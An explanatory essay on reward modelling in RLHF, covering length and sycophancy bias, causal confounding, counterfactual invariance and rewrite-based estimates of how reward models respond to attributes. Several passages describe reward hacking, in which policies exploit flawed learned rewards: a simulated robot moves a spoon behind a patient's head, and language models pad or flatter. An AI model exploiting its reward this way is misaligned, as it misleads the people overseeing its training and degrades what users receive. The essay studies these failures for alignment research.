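# Causal inference and counterfactual invariance in reward models for online RLHF

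## Reward models, online RLHF and the causal terms needed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From thousands of these choices, engineers train a reward model, which gives any prompt and response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score well. The reward model replaces the human judge because no team of people could read everything the policy writes during training.

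A reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including spurious features, which are properties that predict preference in the training data but that the designer says should not affect the reward. The best-known example is response length, and another is agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies that found longer responses overrepresented among the answers people chose, and RLHF can turn a slight skew of this kind into a large one. Researchers have tried to remove spurious features using causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone.

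### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward, and that the wider the gap between two rewards, the more predictable the choice. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To fit the reward model, engineers choose its parameters θ to minimise

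Loss(θ) = −Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over the dataset, y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the one the person turned down. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other. The push is strong where the model has the pair the wrong way round, and it fades as the gap opens in the right direction.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same function of the prompt to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that comparisons can therefore identify differences between rewards but not their absolute level. The loss also doesn't account for why an answer was preferred, so a model that only counted words would be scored as correct on every pair in which the longer answer won.

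### From a score to a policy

The next stage trains the policy to earn reward without straying too far from where it started. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, use the standard objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. The average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. Averaged this way, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly moving is penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses that the reward model still scores accurately.

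This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*) for each prompt. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

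Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out of this solution, so it does no harm that comparisons can't determine the reward's overall level. Errors that differ between two responses do not cancel, because the odds of y against y′ under the optimal policy are the reference odds times exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β). Shen and colleagues set β to 0.05. With this value, an undeserved bonus of 0.1 for a longer answer multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, but they move the policy in the same direction.

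### What "online" can mean

In offline training, the policy learns from a stored set of comparisons, and no new responses are scored. The usual example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the stored pairs without a separate reward model. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses "offline" in this sense.

In online training against a fixed reward model, the policy keeps generating new responses and the reward model scores them, but no person sees them. Confusingly, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls this "offline RLHF", because all the human choices are between responses from the initial policy.

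*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes iterative training in which, each round, engineers fit the reward model to the comparisons they have, update the policy, sample new pairs of responses from it and ask people to judge them. It names Claude and the Llama models among the systems that use this approach. Asghari and colleagues compared a periodic version, which retrained the reward model and policy from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, with an online version, which adjusted both after every batch. A refined online version, which asks about the pairs with the least certain reward estimates, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of training on a fixed set of 200,000. However, the judge in these experiments was a larger reward model rather than a person, so anything spurious in its scores counted as a genuine preference.

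These arrangements differ in whether they can correct a reward model that overvalues length. A fixed reward model keeps this error however long the policy's answers become. Fresh labels can correct it if raters reject the overlong answers. If the raters themselves prefer longer answers, further rounds add more labels that favor length.

### Four reasons why longer answers might win

Suppose a company collects comparisons for a chat assistant and finds that the longer answer wins 65 times out of 100. Whether the assistant should write longer answers depends on what would happen if it did, and we can't determine that from the win rate alone.

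A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second. An intervention sets a variable directly, overriding its usual causes, as when an editor lengthens an answer that would otherwise have been short. Potential outcomes express the same idea for individuals. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's notation, L(x; y, y′) is the verdict a person would give on responses y and y′ to prompt x, whether or not that person sees them. The dataset contains only the verdicts on pairs that people saw.

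Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions under which the observed choice rates equal the average potential verdicts. Consistency requires the recorded verdict to be the one the person would give on that pair. Unconfoundedness requires the texts a person sees to be independent of that person's potential verdicts. Positivity requires every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of occurring. Because no dataset covers every possible text, they relax positivity to combinations of features, so that, for example, long poor answers must occur as well as long good ones.

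Unconfoundedness can fail when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a population of medical experts and laypeople. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw long answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers. Most comparisons containing a long technical answer would then come from people who favour it, and a reward model fitted to the pooled choices would give such answers high scores for laypeople too. Expertise is a confounder because it influences both the length of the answers a person judges (expertise → prompt → length) and how that person judges them (expertise → verdict). Analysing experts and laypeople separately removes the distortion, as long as both groups see both kinds of answer. Assigning prompts at random also removes it, though the two groups will still disagree.

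If the users are all alike, and a writer who has to produce more words fills them with useful detail, then length helps users by adding detail, which improves their verdict (length → detail → verdict). Detail is a mediator, a variable that carries an effect from cause to outcome. This plausibly describes much real data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often favour detailed responses, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for long ones.

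The 65 could also arise because some comparisons never reached the dataset. Perhaps users close the window without voting when they see a dull long answer, but vote on short answers whether they are good or bad. The long answers among the recorded votes would then be better on average, even if length is unrelated to quality among all the answers shown. The causal diagram is length → vote ← quality → verdict. The vote is a collider, which is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains why restricting the data by a collider's value creates an association between its causes. Comparing like with like among the users who voted would not help if all users behave this way. The company would need to record the abandoned comparisons, or get verdicts on a random sample of them.

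Finally, raters may simply like long answers, even padded ones, so that length itself affects the verdict (length → verdict). In this case there is no statistical error to correct, and the designer has to decide whether the reward should reflect that preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier experiments in which two methods of removing length from the reward lowered overall accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

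### Why it matters whether length is a confounder

Shen and colleagues call length a "confounding factor". In their causal graph, it is a nuisance variable that correlates with the prompt and response and also affects the reward. Many later papers use the term just as loosely. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) compared six candidate definitions and settled on one in which a confounder is a covariate that precedes the exposure, and controlling for it, perhaps along with other covariates, removes bias. In a preference comparison, the exposure is the pair of texts a person reads. Length is part of a text and does not precede it, so it cannot confound the text's effect on the person's preference.

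Calling length a confounder is a problem because it leads analysts to hold length constant. Adding a worked example to an answer makes the answer longer, so with length fixed, an answer with the example is compared to one that uses the same number of words on something else. The reward model then learns the example's value relative to those other words, rather than its value to the reader.

Cinelli and colleagues call the general mistake overcontrol bias, in which the analyst blocks part of the effect under study. This bias can enlarge an estimate as well as shrink it. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated data in which higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total. Adjusting for smoking, which lies on the path from education to cancer, raised the estimate to 13 points. The bias can also reverse the sign. If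 extra length adds both useful detail and some tedium, and readers value the detail more than they dislike the tedium, then longer answers are better on balance. An analysis that holds detail fixed would measure only the effect of the tedium, so length would look harmful.

Controlling for a mediator is right when an analyst wants to block the path through it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, for a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model. The cause of interest was which model wrote the answer, and length was an unwanted mediator: model → length → verdict. They fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. Before the correction, telling one model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate from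 22.9% to 64.3%. Afterwards the range was 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena site rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Interpreting the corrected win rate causally still requires assuming that nothing outside the regression affects both length and verdict, but the amount of useful material in an answer probably does.

Shen and colleagues' own remedy, which does not depend on settling any of this, was to train two reward models jointly: a large one, and a small one that received noisy input and was meant to absorb the length signal. They then discarded the small model and trained the policy on the large one. With a policy built on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, responses were about 15% shorter than under an ordinary reward model, and human judges gave the method a win rate of 57.5%, counting ties as half. The rank correlation between reward and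 length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14. The small model can also absorb anything else that is easy to learn from noisy input, including useful detail that correlates with length.

### High accuracy, bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed early on why testing a reward model on unseen comparisons is not enough without considering causes. They used simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. They took a trained controller, mixed in varying amounts of random action to produce 324 runs, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. The labels in the main experiment therefore did not depend on any rater's expertise, carelessness or taste. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true one.

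| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, training successfully optimized the learned reward, but that reward was wrong. The policy trained on it collected 277 points of learned reward on average, against 124 for the policy that reliably fed the patient. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth worked about as well as the absolute distance. The reward model learned to use the signed distance, and the robot received more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. Deleting the irrelevant inputs helped a good deal in the reaching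 task but did not fix the problem in the feeding task, because the spoon's position does matter to the true reward.

Tien and colleagues also tried two fixes. They first penalised the policy for leaving the training distribution, which made performance worse, but they estimated the divergence with a fixed classifier, so their penalty differs from the KL term used in language-model training. They also collected fresh labels on the latest policy's behaviour for fifty rounds, but the policy still performed poorly even though test error was very low. A simulated running task was a partial exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the reward model trained on the largest dataset did score the good policy higher. They attributed the remaining failure to the reinforcement learning.

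These are robots with a few dozen inputs, but the same reasoning applies to text. Accuracy is an average over an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which someone tests the reward model. Optimisation changes the policy, so the reward model then has to score responses from the policy-induced distribution, which the audit may not cover. If the longer answer is also the better one in 95% of the test pairs, a reward model that only counts words scores 95%, and more test pairs of the same kind will not reveal the flaw. A policy trained on that reward model will pad its answers. Language-model benchmarks show a similar but looser gap between a reward model's score and the quality of the policy trained on it. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while top scorers often failed to improve a policy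 that started from a different base model than their own.

To test whether a reward model scores quality or just length, a tester needs pairs of responses in which greater length does not go with higher quality, and a rule for how the scores should behave on those pairs. Most of this literature adopts counterfactual invariance, the rule that the reward should stay the same when only the spurious feature changes.

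## What counterfactual invariance demands of a reward model

Engineers often test a classifier by changing something irrelevant in its input, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checking whether the output moves. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of stress test into a formal requirement. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, restated it for reward models:

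r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

Here T is the prompt together with the response, and Z is the spurious feature, such as length. T(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z. If the dataset contains a 300-word answer, we can read T(300), but the 100-word version, T(100), is counterfactual because nobody wrote it.

The equation must hold for every text, not just on average. A reward model that overrates half of the long answers and underrates the other half by the same amount would violate it.

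When two versions of an answer to the same prompt have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the same odds between them as the reference policy. A reward that is invariant to padding therefore creates no incentive to add padding or to remove padding that the reference policy already produces.

Some features depend on both the prompt and the response. For example, we can make a response stop agreeing with the user by rewriting the response or by changing the opinion the user states in the prompt. Changing the opinion means comparing rewards across two prompts, and the Bradley-Terry model leaves those differences undetermined. A test of invariance to agreement is therefore better justified if it changes only the response.

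### The part of a text that the feature leaves alone

Veitch and colleagues proved that, if Z takes discrete values, every text has a component that Z does not influence, and that a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends only on that component. For example, padding an answer with empty sentences leaves its facts, examples and reasoning intact, so a reward that is invariant to padding can depend on any of them. It can't depend on the word count or the share of sentences that carry information, because padding changes both. It therefore can't penalize an answer for being diluted.

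The component need not be a literal passage of the text. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which the feature adds exactly 2 to a number. This changes the number but not whether it is odd or even, so an invariant predictor can use its parity. But the paper also proves that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the feature does not influence.

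This restriction is severe if length changes by something other than padding. Suppose the company asks its writers for longer answers, and they add useful detail, more examples and a few caveats. All of these now depend on length, and a reward that is invariant to the request can't credit any of them. In the extreme case that Fawkes and Evans consider, where the feature influences every input, the only invariant predictors are almost always constants. A reward model could still use the prompt, which the request doesn't affect, but a reward that depends only on the prompt is useless for choosing between responses.

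### What an invariant reward looks like in the data

Nobody can check the equation directly on ordinary data, because the counterfactual texts are missing. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what pattern, or signature, an invariant predictor f must show in the texts that do exist. The signature depends on how the data arose:

| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must show |
|---|---|
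| The label influences the text | f(T) is independent of Z among texts with the same label |
| The text influences the label. Z and the label may share a cause, but they do not affect which cases enter the dataset | f(T) is independent of Z overall |
| The text influences the label. Z and the label affect which cases enter the dataset, but they share no cause, and their association is "purely spurious" | f(T) is independent of Z among texts with the same label |

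"Purely spurious" means that once we know Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence, the rest of the text provides no more information about the label.

If film critics choose a star rating before writing their reviews, the label influences the text. Suppose comedies get lower ratings than dramas. A model that predicts the rating from the review will then predict lower ratings for comedies on average, even if swapping a comic actor's name for a dramatic one never changes its output. Among reviews with the same rating from critics, this difference between genres should disappear.

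In preference data, the text is written before the rater judges it, which rules out the first row. Quality affects the verdict, and length may be associated with the verdict through a shared cause (quality → verdict ← shared cause → length). The verdict is a collider on this path, so quality and length remain unrelated as long as nobody selects or sorts the data by verdict. An invariant reward should then have the same distribution at every length.

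Selection changes this. Suppose an annotation firm throws out many of the comparisons that the shorter answer won, because it suspects careless rating. In the remaining data, long answers have won more often and so are better on average. An invariant reward will therefore give them higher scores. This difference disappears among answers with the same verdict, provided that length did not influence the verdict and shares no cause with it.

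That proviso is a problem for reward models because raters often prefer longer responses. Wang and colleagues include an arrow from the spurious feature to the verdict in their causal graph. From this graph they derive overall independence, which they call "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. They then add a version that requires independence separately among chosen and rejected responses. The graph doesn't support this version, but they add it because engineers mostly care about a model's ability to produce the chosen responses.

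Penalising a reward model for scoring long and short answers differently among winners, or among losers, can push it towards favouring length. Suppose half of all answers are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Good long answers win 80% of their comparisons, good short ones 60%, poor long ones 40% and poor short ones 20%. A reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for poor ones is invariant to length, and it averages 0.5 on both long and short answers. Among winners, it averages 0.67 on long answers and 0.75 on short ones, because a short answer has to be better to win. Among losers, the averages are 0.25 and 0.33. Adding about 0.08 to the reward of every long answer would close both gaps, so the penalty would encourage the model to do that. Veitch and colleagues likewise found that penalising the wrong kind of dependence can backfire.

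In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, holding the label fixed was the right choice. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%, so the label came before the phrase. A reward that ignored the phrase and gave 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it. This reward is invariant, but it would fail the overall test and pass the test within each label. In real comparisons the label comes last, so success on data built this way is weak evidence about them.

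Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, directly tested how the signature varies. In their setting, Z is a protected class such as race, and the invariance requirement is called counterfactual fairness. They simulated three kinds of bias in a standard income dataset and built a predictor that was invariant by design.

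In the first simulation, the protected class affected the recorded label but not the true one. The paper's real-world example is a justice system in which race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether someone commits it. Raters who reward padding distort preference data in much the same way. The invariant predictor's outputs differed between the classes by 0.0005 overall, but by 0.09 among people with the same label. When the class and the label affected who entered the dataset, the gaps were 0.13 overall and 0.002 among people with the same label.

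In the third simulation, the class and the other inputs determined who entered the dataset. The invariant predictor failed both tests, with gaps of 0.14 and 0.08, but among people who received the same prediction, actual outcomes barely differed by class (a gap of 0.004). Preference data is of this third kind when users close the window on dull long answers without voting on them. If raters don't care about length itself, an engineer with such data should check whether long and short answers with the same reward win equally often.

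### Invariant rewards that fail the test, and others that pass

The case for testing overall independence assumes that nothing else links length to quality. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the signature can fail if the feature shares a cause with the part of the text it does not influence, and writing ability could easily be such a cause.

Suppose a reward measures only quality, and gives 0.8 to answers by able writers and 0.3 to answers by weaker ones. Able writers also write more, so they produce 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones. The averages are then:

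Long answers: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7

Short answers: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4

Padding any of these answers doesn't change its score, so the reward is invariant to padding, yet it fails the independence test by a wide margin. Subtracting 0.3 from every long answer would bring both averages to 0.4, but an answer would then lose 0.3 when padding made it long. In this case, changing the reward to pass the test would destroy the invariance that the test is meant to detect.

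Comparing answers by equally able writers solves the problem, since able writers average 0.8 on both long and short answers and weaker writers average 0.3 on both. Fawkes and Evans proved more generally that an invariant predictor is independent of the feature once we hold fixed a valid adjustment set. Such a set contains variables that together account for every non-causal link between the feature and the prediction. Making this comparison requires a record of those variables. A company usually knows which language model wrote each response, so it can at least compare long and short answers from the same model.

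The prompt is another shared cause. Suppose programming questions draw long answers and trivia questions draw short ones. Adding 1 to the reward of every answer to a programming question would raise the average reward of long answers. A reward model can therefore pass or fail a comparison that pools prompts because of an offset that depends only on the prompt and so has no effect on the optimal policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports the same weakness in its measure of how much a reward relies on a feature, and gives a centred version that avoids it.

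A reward can also pass the independence test while being far from invariant. Suppose half the answers at each length are technical and half are casual, and a reward gives 1 to long technical answers and short casual ones, and 0 to the rest. At either length, half the answers score 1 and half score 0, so the reward is independent of length. But changing any answer's length without changing its style flips its score.

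Fawkes and Evans show that observed data reveal little about how often changing the feature would change the prediction. In their simplest example, the feature and the prediction each take two values. If the prediction is independent of the feature and equally likely to take either value, the data are consistent with changes in the feature never altering the prediction, always altering it, or anything in between. They also proved that, for non-constant predictors with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions, however elaborate, puts any bound on how often the prediction stays the same when the feature changes.

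This limits what we can learn from a common kind of check. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) assesses the invariance of its reward model, CausalRM, partly by plotting average reward against length for the chosen answers to mathematics problems. CausalRM's scores vary less with length than the baselines' do. We would hope to see a flat line, but errors that cancel would also produce one. A sloping line might only mean that harder problems need longer solutions and happen to have a different reward level.

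### Who decides that a feature is spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises by coincidence or from a shared cause. Machine-learning researchers use the term more freely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers judge a correlation by what it does in practice, including whether it helps with the task and fits their wider goals. Veitch and colleagues openly rely on such a judgment, informally describing a spurious correlation as dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

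Suppose a randomised experiment shows that raters pick the longer of two equally informative answers 60% of the time because they like long answers. One designer keeps this preference in the reward, arguing that users are entitled to their tastes, while another removes it, arguing that padding wastes readers' time. They agree on all the facts, so more comparisons would not settle their disagreement.

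*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a less subjective definition, under which a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once we know the prompt and the other listed features. But applying this definition requires knowing the true reward, which preference data only partly determine. Length, the standard example of a spurious feature, would also generally not qualify. The paper treats length as affecting true reward directly, because longer answers can be more comprehensive, and also indirectly, through other features such as hedging.

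Comparing reward models with people can help a designer decide which features to correct for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of responses that differed in one feature, and compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and for jargon, but about 15% for structured formatting. If the aim is to reproduce people's preferences, vagueness and jargon clearly need correcting and formatting mostly doesn't. A designer who thinks people overvalue formatting will want to correct for that as well.

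Agreement with the user is harder to classify, because it is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets on how much they validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward invariant to agreement itself would score a response confirming a true claim no higher than one denying it. The designer needs to make the reward invariant to a narrower feature, such as flattering phrases that leave the substance of the answer unchanged.

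For some features, invariance is the wrong goal. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) consider answers that open with an expression of doubt. They want a reward model that can do the task to rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. Hedging should therefore lower the reward of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one, and a reward that is invariant to hedging can't do either.

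### What it means to halve an answer

Even if everyone agrees that length should not affect the reward, we still have to define what it means to change a response's length. Wang and colleagues note that it is "very hard" to create the length-50 counterfactual of a length-100 response. Suppose a 400-word answer explains a method, works through an example and ends with two warnings. We could cut it to 200 words by deleting the example, by deleting the warnings, or by condensing everything into terse notes that a beginner couldn't follow. Each edit produces a different 200-word counterfactual, T(200). If we accept the version without the example, an invariant reward model must score it the same as the original, so it can't give any credit for the example.

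Counterfactuals about people raise the same difficulty. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, to be White. He might have been born to White parents, or his parents might have been born to White parents, and it is unclear whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. With text, we can at least write out the alternative version, but we still have to choose which alternative counts.

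*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) makes the choice explicit with a hypothetical intervention in which the writer is told to use a different linguistic property, such as politeness. This gives the counterfactual a definite meaning, but the result depends on the instruction. A writer told to reach 400 words may pad, while one told to explain more fully will add content. An invariant reward must not depend on anything the writer changes in response to the instruction.

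Research on how texts affect readers distinguishes two effects that are easy to confuse here. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. For example, optimistic texts also tend to express positive emotion, and optimism is hard to interpret without that emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of the attribute alone, averaged over all possible variations in the rest of the text. In the able-writers example, the natural effect of length on the reward is 0.3, while its isolated effect is zero.

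Invariance requires the isolated effect to be zero for every text, not only on average. Estimating even the average requires a good description of everything else in the text. If the description omits a feature that correlates with length and also affects the reward, such as the number of worked examples, the estimated effect of length will include some of that feature's effect.

Lengthening is usually easier to define than shortening, because an editor can add words without removing anything. Mathematics is especially convenient because we can check whether the answer is still right. Fein and colleagues had a language model write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and then expand them to an average of 477. They explicitly require only that length not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. Such rewriting only approximates an intervention on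 length, because the longer solution may also explain more.

Their test is also weaker than the invariance they aim for. It compares how often a reward model scores the short correct solution above a wrong one with how often it scores the long correct solution above the same wrong one. By this measure, several recent reward models penalise verbosity, which suggests that efforts to remove length bias have gone too far. But suppose a reward model gives the wrong solution 0, the long correct one 2 and the short correct one 5. The model passes because both correct solutions beat the wrong one, but the gap of 3 between them violates invariance, and a policy trained on this reward would learn to be brief.

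## Measuring how much a reward model responds to length or tone

A more informative test would measure how much the score changes when an answer gets longer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) approaches this the way a medical researcher would study the effect of a drug. The treatment is an attribute of the response, such as being long or having a positive tone, and the outcome is the reward model's score. Human raters aren't involved, because the aim is to find out what the reward model responds to, whether or not people respond to it too.

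The attribute W is either present (1) or absent (0), so a tester has to divide responses into long and short ones. Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of a response with and without the attribute that are otherwise identical. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[ r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0)) ]

The average is over the prompts X and responses in the test data. We can also average over only the responses that are already long, or only those that are short. These averages may differ, since adding a second paragraph might raise the reward a lot, while adding a tenth might barely raise it.

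### Three estimates of one effect

The easiest way to estimate the effect of length is to subtract the average score of the short responses from the average score of the long ones. If long responses also tend to be more helpful, this estimate attributes to length some of the score that comes from helpfulness.

The second option is to have a language model rewrite each response to the opposite length and compare the scores of the original and the rewrite. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", but it also corrected typos, tidied the formatting, removed stray HTML tags and made the tone slightly more formal. If the reward model scores tidy text higher, some of the difference in score comes from the tidying.

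RATE adds a second rewrite, in which GPT-4o returns the first rewrite to the original length. The tester then compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. Doing this for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

An invented example shows how the three estimates can disagree. Suppose a reward model gives up to 6 points for content, 1 point for being long and 2 points for tidy formatting, so the true effect of length is 1 point. The test data contain a long, untidy answer with 6 points of content and a short, tidy answer with 3 points. The rewriter preserves content and always leaves the text tidy.

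| Invented scores | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, untidy answer | 7 (long) | 8 (short) | 9 (long) |
| Short, tidy answer | 5 (short) | 6 (long) | 5 (short) |

The naive estimate is 7 − 5 = 2, which is too high because the long answer has better content. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives 7 − 8 = −1 for the first answer and 6 − 5 = 1 for the second, an average of zero. Comparing each answer's two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1, from 9 − 8 for the first answer and 6 − 5 for the second.

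### Why a second rewrite removes the error

Reber and colleagues divide a response into the target attribute W, the features Z that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and the incidental features ξ that it may alter, such as formatting. They assume that the score is a sum of two parts:

r = f(X, W, Z) + g(X, ξ)

Take a long original with incidental features ξ₀, and let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the incidental features after the first and second rewrites. Then:

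Original − first rewrite = [f(X, 1, Z) − f(X, 0, Z)] + g(X, ξ₀) − g(X, ξ₁)

Second rewrite − first rewrite = [f(X, 1, Z) − f(X, 0, Z)] + g(X, ξ₂) − g(X, ξ₁)

The bracketed term is the effect of length. In the second equation, both leftover terms come from how GPT-4o writes. If ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, these terms have the same average, so they cancel when averaged over many responses. In the first equation, ξ₀ comes from whoever wrote the original, so the terms generally don't cancel.

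The leftover terms in the single-rewrite comparison have the opposite sign for short originals, so the errors can offset each other when the data contain equal numbers of long and short answers that are equally untidy. The errors distort the estimate most when untidiness is correlated with length, as in the invented example.

The argument for RATE fails if the rewriter behaves differently in the two directions. If it produced tidy text when lengthening and untidy text when shortening, both comparisons between rewrites would give 3, because they would count the effect of tidiness as an effect of length. This could easily happen with a rewriter that adds bullet points whenever it lengthens a response.

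RATE also requires the score to be a sum of separate contributions from the attribute and the incidental features. If tidiness were worth 4 points in a long answer and 2 in a short one, RATE would again give 3 as the effect of length. That is right for tidy answers, but lengthening an untidy original would add only 1 point. More generally, when incidental features interact with the attribute, RATE measures the attribute's effect on the score of text written in GPT-4o's style, which may not be the style of the responses being tested.

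### What the experiments found

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, so they knew the estimate should be close to zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to change its opening, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite and stayed at −5.6 after the second. The single-rewrite estimate therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers this review's score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an effect of zero. As the researchers misspelled more words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

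They also replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which length should hardly affect, and raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate followed the correlation between length and sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate started near zero and drifted downwards, while RATE's stayed constant. These tests suit RATE well, particularly the first, because GPT-4o corrects typos in whichever direction it rewrites.

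Reber and colleagues then tested FsfairX and two other reward models, ArmoRM and NCSOFT's OffsetBias model, on film reviews, answers to general-knowledge questions and assistant responses. They measured effects in Cohen's d, which divides a difference in averages by the spread of the scores. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for positive sentiment. The researchers suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. NCSOFT designed its model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. RATE's estimates show a smaller reduction in length bias than the naive comparison does, and they suggest that the model may have started penalising complexity.

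ArmoRM gave eight randomly chosen answers to general-knowledge questions scores between 0.08 and 0.14. When each answer was compared with a single rewrite, the longer version scored higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019. With RATE, the longer version scored higher five times and lower three times, and the average difference was 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's response to length, but they show how much of an apparent preference can come from the rewriting.

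Length bias may still be real. In their test on school mathematics, Fein and colleagues found significant effects of length in all five reward models, including an older one that favoured verbose solutions. However, only the verbose solutions had been rewritten, so other changes made in the rewrite may explain part of the difference.

Some changes in tone can be tested without a rewriter. Fein and colleagues measured the effect of hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer, which leaves the answer unchanged. Reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. All five models also scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones.

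### Rewrites that change the answer

A second rewrite can't restore content that the first one removed. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original response summarises a conversation about treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that more helpful, it wrote a request for more details about pills. ArmoRM scored the original 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The single-rewrite comparison therefore gives helpfulness an effect of 0.117, while RATE gives −0.007. RATE is further from the truth here because the first rewrite removed features that RATE needs to hold fixed.

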